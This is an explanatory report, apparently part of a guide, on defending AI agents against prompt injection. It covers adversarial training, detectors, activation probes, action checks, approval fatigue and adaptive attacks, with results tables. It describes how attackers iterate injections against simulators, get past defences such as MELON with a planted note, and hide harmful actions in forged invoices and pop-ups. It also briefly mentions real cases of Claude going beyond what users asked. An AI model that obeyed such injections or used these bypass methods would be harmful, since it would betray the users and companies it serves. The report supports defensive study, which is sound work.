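OpenAI's attacker model can send a draft injection to a simulator while it is still reasoning. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection, and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent noticed the injection at the third step, for example, the attacker can see what revealed it and revise the text. The attacker repeats this several times before submitting a final attack. Outsiders don't get these reasoning traces, so OpenAI hopes its attacker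 will find weaknesses before they do. The attacker found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had found, including some that steered the agent through hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trains the agent against the best attacks, prioritising those that currently succeed. By the time of the post, it had released a retrained model to all Atlas users. The company also uses the traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and feeds attacks seen in real use back into the process. The post gives no attack success rates from before and after retraining, so it doesn't show how much safer the new model was.

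The successor to this system, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), trains an attacker and a varied group of defending models together. The attacker earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn theirs by resisting it and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body or a banner on a web page. OpenAI used the finished attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because the model was trained on this attacker's injections, the figure is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers that use different methods.

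Anthropic describes a similar use of reinforcement learning in a post on the browser agent that uses Claude Opus 4.5. The company places injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound urgent or official.

### What Google found with Gemini

The most detailed public account of adversarial training is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences. The attacker planted text in an email or calendar invitation to make the model send out private data that the attacker did not know in advance, such as a passport number. In every setting, at least one of three automated methods produced an injection that worked in more than 70% of test cases. Finding a highly successful injection cost less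 than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data, then inserted thousands of successful injections. They added a warning to the prompt and kept only the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model on these responses and added reinforcement learning.

The table shows how often each method's best injection stole a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic produce injections in ordinary language, whereas Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

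| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered attack success rates by an average of 47 percentage points, with no noticeable loss of general ability. It worked best against the random-looking strings. When attacks used ordinary language to target the calendar tool, a tool left out of the training, it cut Actor-Critic's success rate by more than a third but barely affected TAP's. The accounts-payable agent may face this harder case, because a supplier's invoice is fluent text and the agent's payment tool may be one the provider has never seen.

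In an easier test, which used 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% for the old model to 18% for the new one. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had run only this test.

They also compared successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 onwards. The models became much more capable without becoming similarly resistant, and some that followed instructions better were easier to attack. This fits the earlier finding that only the larger vision models obeyed text written on a picture of a tiger. OpenAI, however, has found that smarter models are less likely to fall for crude commands. These findings can both be true because a capable model may recognise an obvious trick but be better at carrying out a subtle one. Upgrading to a more capable model therefore won't necessarily make a company's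 agent safer. Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0 and was also specially trained, so the table doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

A warning sometimes worked better than the training. Shi and colleagues added an instruction after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. They caution that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where an attack needs only one extra tool call. Spotlighting, which they also tried on Gemini 2.0, helped only slightly.

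### Why a trained model can still fail

Training adjusts a model's weights to make harmful tool calls less likely in the developer's examples. It usually makes them less likely in similar cases too, but it sets no upper limit on their probability for every other input. Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case loss, but the attacks that developers find give only a lower bound on that loss, since a better attacker might find something worse. If the developer's attacker stops succeeding, the model may be secure, or the attacker may have missed an attack that works. Shi and colleagues conclude that training protects against known attacks, but that nobody can quantify its protection against unknown ones.

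The weights also stay the same between releases, which gives an attacker time to search for attacks that work. Guo and colleagues froze their trained GPT-5 Mini and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacks rarely succeeded at first but succeeded more often as the attacker trained. Adding a second model to check the responses slowed this increase.

An attacker can practise on a copy of the victim's system. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then used the resulting attack on the real machine. The attack cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item costing over $100 and offered it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. A thief who rents the model behind the accounts-payable agent could rehearse a forged invoice in much the same way, but would have to guess the agent's instructions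 and tools.

Once a malicious invoice works, the thief can keep sending variations of it. A clerk who discovers the fraud will be more careful next time, but the model will respond as before until the provider replaces it or the company changes the system around it. Retraining and testing take time, so the company may need to block the sender or remove the model's access to a tool first.

### From text to images

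The accounts-payable agent reads scans, so the team needs to know whether resistance learned from text also works on pictures. The best direct evidence comes from Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar's *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). They took 7,192 training examples in which a system rule, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs, either agreed or conflicted with a user's request. For a second set, they turned each request into a picture of its text, and for a third, they mixed the two. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on each set.

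Text training carried over only partly to pictures. When a picture contained a harmful request, the smaller model complied 13.8% of the time with written safety rules alone, 9.8% after text training and never after mixed training. When the request was split between the picture and the accompanying text, it complied 27.0%, 11.2% and 5.4% of the time, respectively. Training on pictures without conflicts was not enough and left the rate for split requests at 22.6%. On web-agent tasks, the larger model's rate fell from 23.2% with written rules to 20.0% after text training and 18.0% after mixed training.

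Mixed training did not always help. When the text in the picture was mirrored, the larger model complied more often after mixed training (15.3%) than with written rules alone (10.6%). The automated judge that scored the responses agreed with human reviewers only 80% of the time.

A more serious problem for accounts payable is that these tests covered harmful requests from users and prompted the models to treat instructions in images as user input. That makes sense when a user uploads a picture, but it gives a scan from a stranger too much authority. A model trained this way might refuse a request for malware printed on an invoice and still follow a polite request to send a contract. The team needs a model trained to treat text in a scan as a tool result.

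The large providers have published little evidence on whether this training works against instructions hidden in images. Shi and colleagues tested mostly text, and OpenAI's post on GPT-Red gives no separate results for images. Training on images of text may also do little against optimised pixel changes, which contain no words for the model to rank.

### What to ask a model provider

The team can't inspect how a closed model was trained, but it can ask the developer. Specific questions are more useful than asking whether the model is "protected against prompt injection".

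| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which role should our software give to emails, extracted text and scans? | The wrong label can give an outsider's text the user's authority |
| Did training include injections in scans and screenshots, written by someone other than the user? | Resistance to harmful requests from users doesn't show resistance to a forged invoice |
| Did the training attacks target the current model, and which tools and attack methods did you keep out of training for the tests? | Old attacks and familiar tools make a model look safer than it is |
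| Do your results cover the model alone or the model with other safeguards, and which of those safeguards will we get? | A company that builds its own agent may receive only the model |
| How often does the trained model refuse or ignore legitimate instructions? | An agent that rejects genuine invoices creates work for the clerks |
| How long do you take to release a retrained model after finding a new attack, and will you tell us about the attack? | The old model remains vulnerable in the meantime |

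Anthropic's results for its Chrome extension show how much the fourth question matters. An automated attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. Anthropic says even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

The last question also affects how the company manages updates. Staying on a fixed version of the model, as many companies do to avoid unexpected changes in behaviour, would leave this agent with weaknesses that the provider has already fixed in newer versions. If the company stays on a fixed version, it should agree with the provider how it will learn of new attacks, and be ready to test and install a replacement quickly.

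## Detecting injections and checking the agent's actions

Even a model trained to ignore injected instructions will follow some of them, so companies add checks around it. A detector inspects content before it reaches the model, and an action check inspects each tool call before the software carries it out.

Detectors and action checks both have blind spots. When the forged £8,400 invoice arrives, a detector can read the notice near the foot of the page if its copy is clear enough. But it can't tell whether the model will obey the notice, and a supplier might have a good reason to ask for a copy of its contract. An action check examines what the model has decided to do, which here is to email a contract outside the company. The clerk only told the agent to process invoices, so the check has good grounds to stop the email. The payment is harder to judge because the clerk did ask for payments,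 and the check can't tell a thief's account number from the supplier's without consulting the supplier's record.

### Text and screenshot classifiers

Many detectors are small language models that label text as harmless or malicious. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's PromptGuard 2. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters and classifies 512 tokens in about a tenth of a second. Its predecessor was designed to flag any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit tricks, such as telling a model to disregard its previous instructions. This makes the detector more practical, but it can miss an injection worded as an ordinary request, such as a polite request for a contract.

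Other detectors inspect screenshots. WARD, a small vision-language model, receives the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML. SnapGuard measures the screenshot's visual complexity and uses OCR to find phrases that call for an action. When Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard on their pop-ups, nearly all its alarms came from the complexity measure rather than the OCR check.

A detector that receives only the screenshot can't determine where a button leads. Retraining doesn't easily solve this, because a malicious sign-in notice can look the same as a genuine one. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD detector on their attack pop-ups, it stopped those attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for computer agents and 77% for browser agents.

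### Activation probes

A probe doesn't read the content itself. As a model processes its input, each layer produces vectors called activations or hidden states. A linear probe takes one such vector, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights w and b come from training on labelled examples. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and researchers later turned it into a safety monitor.

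Probes add little computation because the model already computes h. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite work in which placing probes in front of larger classifiers cut computing costs by more than a factor of ten. However, a company can build a probe only if it has access to the activations. It has that access when it hosts an open model, but with a closed model it depends on the provider.

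Researchers often rate probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built a probe with a near-perfect AUC and then examined what it had learned.

They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, and 80 recorded web tasks. At one step of each task, they inserted an attack in one of three places: a banner on the screenshot, the text description of the page, or the result of a tool call. They trained a separate probe for each place on 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others, which contained about 200 clean steps and 20 attacked ones. At every step the model received the correct history of actions, so the experiment measured whether the probe detected an injection, not whether the attack worked.

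The probe for banners scored 0.998. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, it raised false alarms on only 0.5% of clean steps. But only the attacked screenshots had a banner, so the probe might have learned just to detect banners. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the malicious banner with three harmless ones in the same position and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
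|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not tell the malicious instruction from gibberish. It ranked the malicious banner above harmless instructions more often than not, so it may have learned something about meaning. But it also ranked harmless instructions above clean steps almost every time.

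The probes for text in the page description and in tool results scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four numbers, without the text itself, scored 1.000 on both. One of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which was zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. This classifier would be useless in practice because a real monitor has no clean version to compare with, but its perfect score shows that the test could be passed without recognising malicious content. A probe trained only on the two kinds of text attack did no better than guessing on banners (0.512), so a company that trains a probe on emails may miss attacks in scans.

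The study covers one model and 20 test tasks, and Li and colleagues added the extra banners only after seeing the probe's score of 0.998. They used just five harmless instructions, and the scrambled text kept some of the attack's typography. They therefore claim only that the high score is not evidence that the probe detects malicious content, not that the probe ignores meaning.

Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem in six open models working on AgentDojo's text tasks. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of its texts were enough to reach an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98. They then tested ordinary probes on "clean twins", each of which is the same moment of the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to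 bring a laptop to a workshop. Invoices often contain such instructions, such as a request to quote the order number when paying.

Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut false alarms on twins to 17% and on harmless instructions to 33%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. The team should therefore ask any vendor for results on harmless material that closely resembles attacks, preferably the team's own invoices. Kale and Vishwanath did not test an adaptive attacker, who could look for wording that a probe scores as harmless.

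### Ten attacks in a million items

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, which makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 emails, attachments and web pages in a year, and ten of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of attacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
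| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The detector gives about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If r is its recall, f its false-alarm rate and b the share of items that are malicious, the probability that a flagged item is malicious is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)) ≈ 0.001.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, although the detector is right about 99% of the items it inspects.

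If the software blocked every flagged item, the company would lose about 27 legitimate emails, invoices and web pages a day. A clerk who reviewed the flagged items at two minutes each would spend almost an hour a day on them and find a real attack about once every five weeks. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, the clerk might well dismiss the real one. An automatic second check is more practical. Kale and Vishwanath say a detector built on a large language model typically takes about a second per item, so checking 10,000 items a year would take less than three hours of computing.

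Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless item in 100,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to test about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm. The 200 clean steps in Li and colleagues' test would be far too few to confirm it, even if their probe had recognised malicious content perfectly.

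AUC is a poor measure of performance at such low false-alarm rates because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use. On English text, the first version of PromptGuard had a slightly higher AUC (0.987) than the larger version of PromptGuard 2 (0.98). But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks, while the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%, according to Chennabasappa and colleagues.

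The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose an item has probability p of being malicious, an attack that gets through costs L and a false alarm costs c. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)c,

assuming that the action stops the attack. A second automatic check costs very little, so the team can set a low threshold for it. Rejecting an honest supplier's invoice costs a late payment and an angry phone call, so outright blocking needs a much higher one.

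### Comparing actions with the task

An action check looks for a mismatch between a tool call and the user's request. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones et al., 2026) introduces DeAction, which checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model first approves actions that are clearly part of the task, such as opening the mail program to send an email. Actions that aren't clearly part of the task get a longer analysis, which looks for injected instructions on the screen, interprets the proposed click or keystroke, predicts its result and compares that result with the task. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which can try again.

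DeAction cut attack success rates from 60% to 6% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. It had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Its checks averaged 7.2 seconds per step, about a quarter of the total time. But the attacks in these tests were not designed to get past DeAction, and Zhang and colleagues' adaptive pop-ups usually got past it.

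Ning and colleagues also tested DeAction on 2,264 recorded actions that human annotators had labelled. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of the actions that didn't fit the task, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on how common wrong actions are, and they made up 44% of this test set. The results imply that DeAction flagged about 7% of the correct actions. At that rate, if only one action in a thousand were wrong, about 99% of its alarms would be false. False alarms do less harm with DeAction than with a system that blocks actions outright, because the agent usually just loses a few seconds revising its action. However, in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used a smaller model for the check, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with a browser agent.

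DeAction reads the screen, so a well-disguised injection can mislead both DeAction and the agent. Google avoids this in Chrome's agent by checking actions with a separate model that receives no unfiltered web content. Parker (2025), of the Chrome security team, describes this "User Alignment Critic" in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The critic receives information about each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

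The critic has less context, so it may miss a false detail in a plausible action. Chrome therefore has other safeguards. A classifier checks every page for injections while the agent plans its next step. Another component, also isolated from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent may only read some of these sites but may also click or type on others, though the first version tracked only a single list. Ordinary code stops the agent from opening web addresses it has made up, because they could contain private data.

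### Asking a person

Chrome's agent must also get the user's permission before it visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. It tries to pause for confirmation before a purchase, a payment or a message too, but Chrome relies partly on a model to recognise that these steps are sensitive.

Confirmation works only if people read what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know the experiment's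 purpose.

Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers as a replacement for these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still missed 11%.

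The dangerous commands in this experiment were visible, but a person can also approve an attack because the screen doesn't show the information needed to recognise it. A clerk asked to approve a click on "Sign in" can't see that the button leads to a copy of the supplier's website, and a payment summary written by a hijacked agent may be false.

Ordinary code should therefore build the approval screen from the actual tool call and the company's records. For a payment, the screen should show the account number that will receive the money, the number on file and the original invoice. Asking for approval less often may also help. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the broader plans Claude presents. The difference may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but the team could still let routine payments through without a prompt and ask the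 clerk only about unusual ones.

### The two layers of auto mode

Auto mode combines a detector with an action check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the two work together.

A probe scans files, web pages and tool call results before Claude reads them. If the content looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request. Claude still receives the content, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the software blocked the content.

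Fixed rules allow Claude to take low-risk steps such as reading files and editing code inside the project. A classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original description, checks all other proposed actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision. Claude can look for a safer approach after a refusal, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user.

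The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain injections. It also removes Claude's explanations because a hijacked or mistaken agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. If a file tells Claude to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. However, it can't trace where Claude got a detail. In accounts payable, such a classifier couldn't determine whether an account number came from the supplier's record or a forged invoice.

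Every action check involves a similar choice about what it may read.

| Action check | What it receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction | The task, the screen, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action | Injected text on the screen can mislead it |
| AlignmentCheck, from Meta's LlamaFirewall | The user's goal, the agent's reasoning and its actions | A hijacked agent's reasoning can make a bad action look justified |
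| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and information about the proposed action | It may lack the context to spot a false detail |
| Auto mode's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | It can't tell where a detail came from |

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. It also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

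Adding a second stage to the classifier raises the miss rate because an attack gets through if either stage allows it. Adding the probe should let fewer attacks through, since an injection has to get past both the probe and the classifier to succeed.

### When one attack defeats both layers

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and an action check also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

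P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(action check misses, given that the detector missed).

The second factor is 10% only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack the detector misses is no harder for the action check to catch than any other attack. If both layers miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 10%.

Chennabasappa and colleagues applied PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. Without a defence, 17.63% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 reduced this to 7.53%, AlignmentCheck to 2.89% and the two together to 1.75%.

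PromptGuard 2 therefore missed 42.7% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4%. If the two failed independently, 7.0% of those attacks would get past both, for an overall success rate of 1.23%. The actual rate was about 40% higher because AlignmentCheck missed 23% of the attacks that got past PromptGuard 2, compared with 16.4% of all of them. The second layer still helped a great deal. However, all these attacks used one fixed template, and an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that both layers miss.

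The easiest way for an attacker to get past both the detector and the action check is to make the injected request plausible. Suppose a clerk tells an accounts-payable agent to answer the day's supplier emails, and one of them asks for a copy of the current contract so that the sender can check the payment terms. The detector finds ordinary business language. The action check finds a reply to a supplier's email, which is what the clerk asked for. Both layers let the request through, even though they receive different information.

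Willison describes a similar problem for programming agents. The instructions for a piece of software could tell the agent to fetch test files with a helper program that secretly steals data. Downloading such a helper is a normal step, and Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would protect against it. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. However, Willison (2026) later relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one of his attacks works 80% of the time.

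Layers can also fail together because they use the same model or were trained on the same examples. Using different models and giving them different inputs should reduce the number of attacks that both layers miss, but the team can't assume that it has. The team should run the action check on the attacks that got past the detector and use that miss rate in the formula. For payments, comparing the invoice's account number with the one on file adds a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the invoice is.

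## Measuring how often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how often they tried and what counted as success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, shows how much the rate can differ when measured per attempt and per scenario. When Anthropic tested the model as a programming agent without additional safeguards, 0.56% of attack attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

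Both figures describe the same 8,000 attempts, 200 in each scenario. About 45 attempts succeeded, all in 13 scenarios. The rate per attempt describes an attacker who gets one try, while the rate per scenario describes one who can keep trying, as an attacker who emails invoices usually can. Developers also report the rate within k attempts, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a scenario succeeds.

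An attack can also fail because the agent never opened the page that contained it. If a test counts this as resistance, an agent can look safe just because it skips pages. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports browser tests that counted only the attacks the model encountered. For Opus 5, Anthropic chose browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack.

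### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, often to target other systems. It is easy to run and repeat, so a team can use it to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But it can't measure how well a defence works against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or learns from its responses.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers chose a suitable attack for each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

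Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes injections, scores how close each one comes to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising injections. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker also uses the scores to train the model that writes the injections. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

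Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the real instruction | 96% success |
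| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the content stops a model from repeating a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%.

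Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get past it, as happened with MELON. After the normal run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results and runs the agent again. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably comes from an injection, because the second run doesn't include the user's request. An attacker who knew this added a note telling any software that was summarising the file to ignore the injected instructions. The agent then followed the injection only in the normal run, so MELON had no matching call to detect.

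Nasr and colleagues had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They set no tight limit on computing power, and their search attack received each detector's confidence score. They followed each defence's own test procedure, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences was a hard limit, so the results aren't evidence against hard limits such as a payment system that rejects unknown account numbers.

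Automated attacks alone would have missed some weaknesses. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can never prove a defence robust, even if they try hard to break it and fail.

### Pop-ups revised against each defence

Zhang and colleagues extended adaptive testing to agents that read screenshots. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 web pages, half for computer agents and half for browser agents. Each half combines ten websites with six routine-looking pop-ups and three harmful goals: downloading a file, signing in on a fake page and granting a permission.

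Both types of agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacker used the same model and had a description of the defence. It tried the original pop-up, read the defence's response, and changed its wording or appearance, for up to ten rounds. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times. Averaged over the defences, these attacks succeeded in 91.99% of runs against browser agents and 91.87% against computer agents.

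The fixed pop-ups had already succeeded in an average of 81.4% and 78.2% of runs. With no defence, the rates were 89.3% and 92.0%. The headline figure of about 92% therefore mostly reflects how readily this small model follows a plausible pop-up. Adapting the pop-ups made the most difference against the few defences that had seemed to work.

| Defence | Browser, fixed | Browser, adaptive | Computer, fixed | Computer, adaptive |
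|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

A team that ran only the fixed test on SnapGuard would have overestimated its protection, expecting it to stop about five in six attacks on the team's browser agent. Plain borders in the screenshots had set off many of SnapGuard's alarms, and the adaptive attacker could change the page's background. Results also depend on which fixed attack is used. Several of the defences cut attack success to nearly zero when Zhang and colleagues used the openly malicious pop-ups from VPI-Bench.

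The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent to prepare such a page. Pages tuned against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked unchanged on two other models. The pages succeeded against Gemma 4 12B in 84.1% of browser runs and 92.2% of computer runs, and against Muse Glimmer 30B in 94.7% and 83.9%. Zhang and colleagues tested no large commercial model. They also counted a fake sign-in as successful once the agent typed anything on the page, whether or not it entered a working password.

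### The Gray Swan competition

Commercial models did far better against human attackers in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition.

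Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and the attacker one place to write, such as the body of an email. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the answer. Concealment matters in accounts payable too, because a clerk is more likely to read the agent's report than its record of tool calls.

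Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

These rates could overstate or understate the danger to a company. Unlike a stranger emailing an invoice, the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what single-turn attacks achieve. But the rates also average over beginners and exploratory attempts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert would probably succeed more often than the average.

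Attacks that worked on the strongest model also worked most often on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that tests only with attacks collected from weak models will therefore underestimate its risk. One family of near-identical attacks, based on the claim that the model was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

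### Claude Opus 5 and its rivals

Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark from a new round of the competition, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic's system card gives these success rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
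| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. It tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some, and that would, if anything, favour the rivals. In the card, Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the others, because contestants had developed the attacks partly against that model. The benchmark is also fixed, and nobody adapted its 1,130 attacks to Opus 5. After the original competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, so developers may have trained on similar material.

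The card therefore adds tests against attackers who refine their methods. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, and browser use with attacks written by professional testers. Each cell below gives the success rate per attempt, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that reason before answering.

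| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
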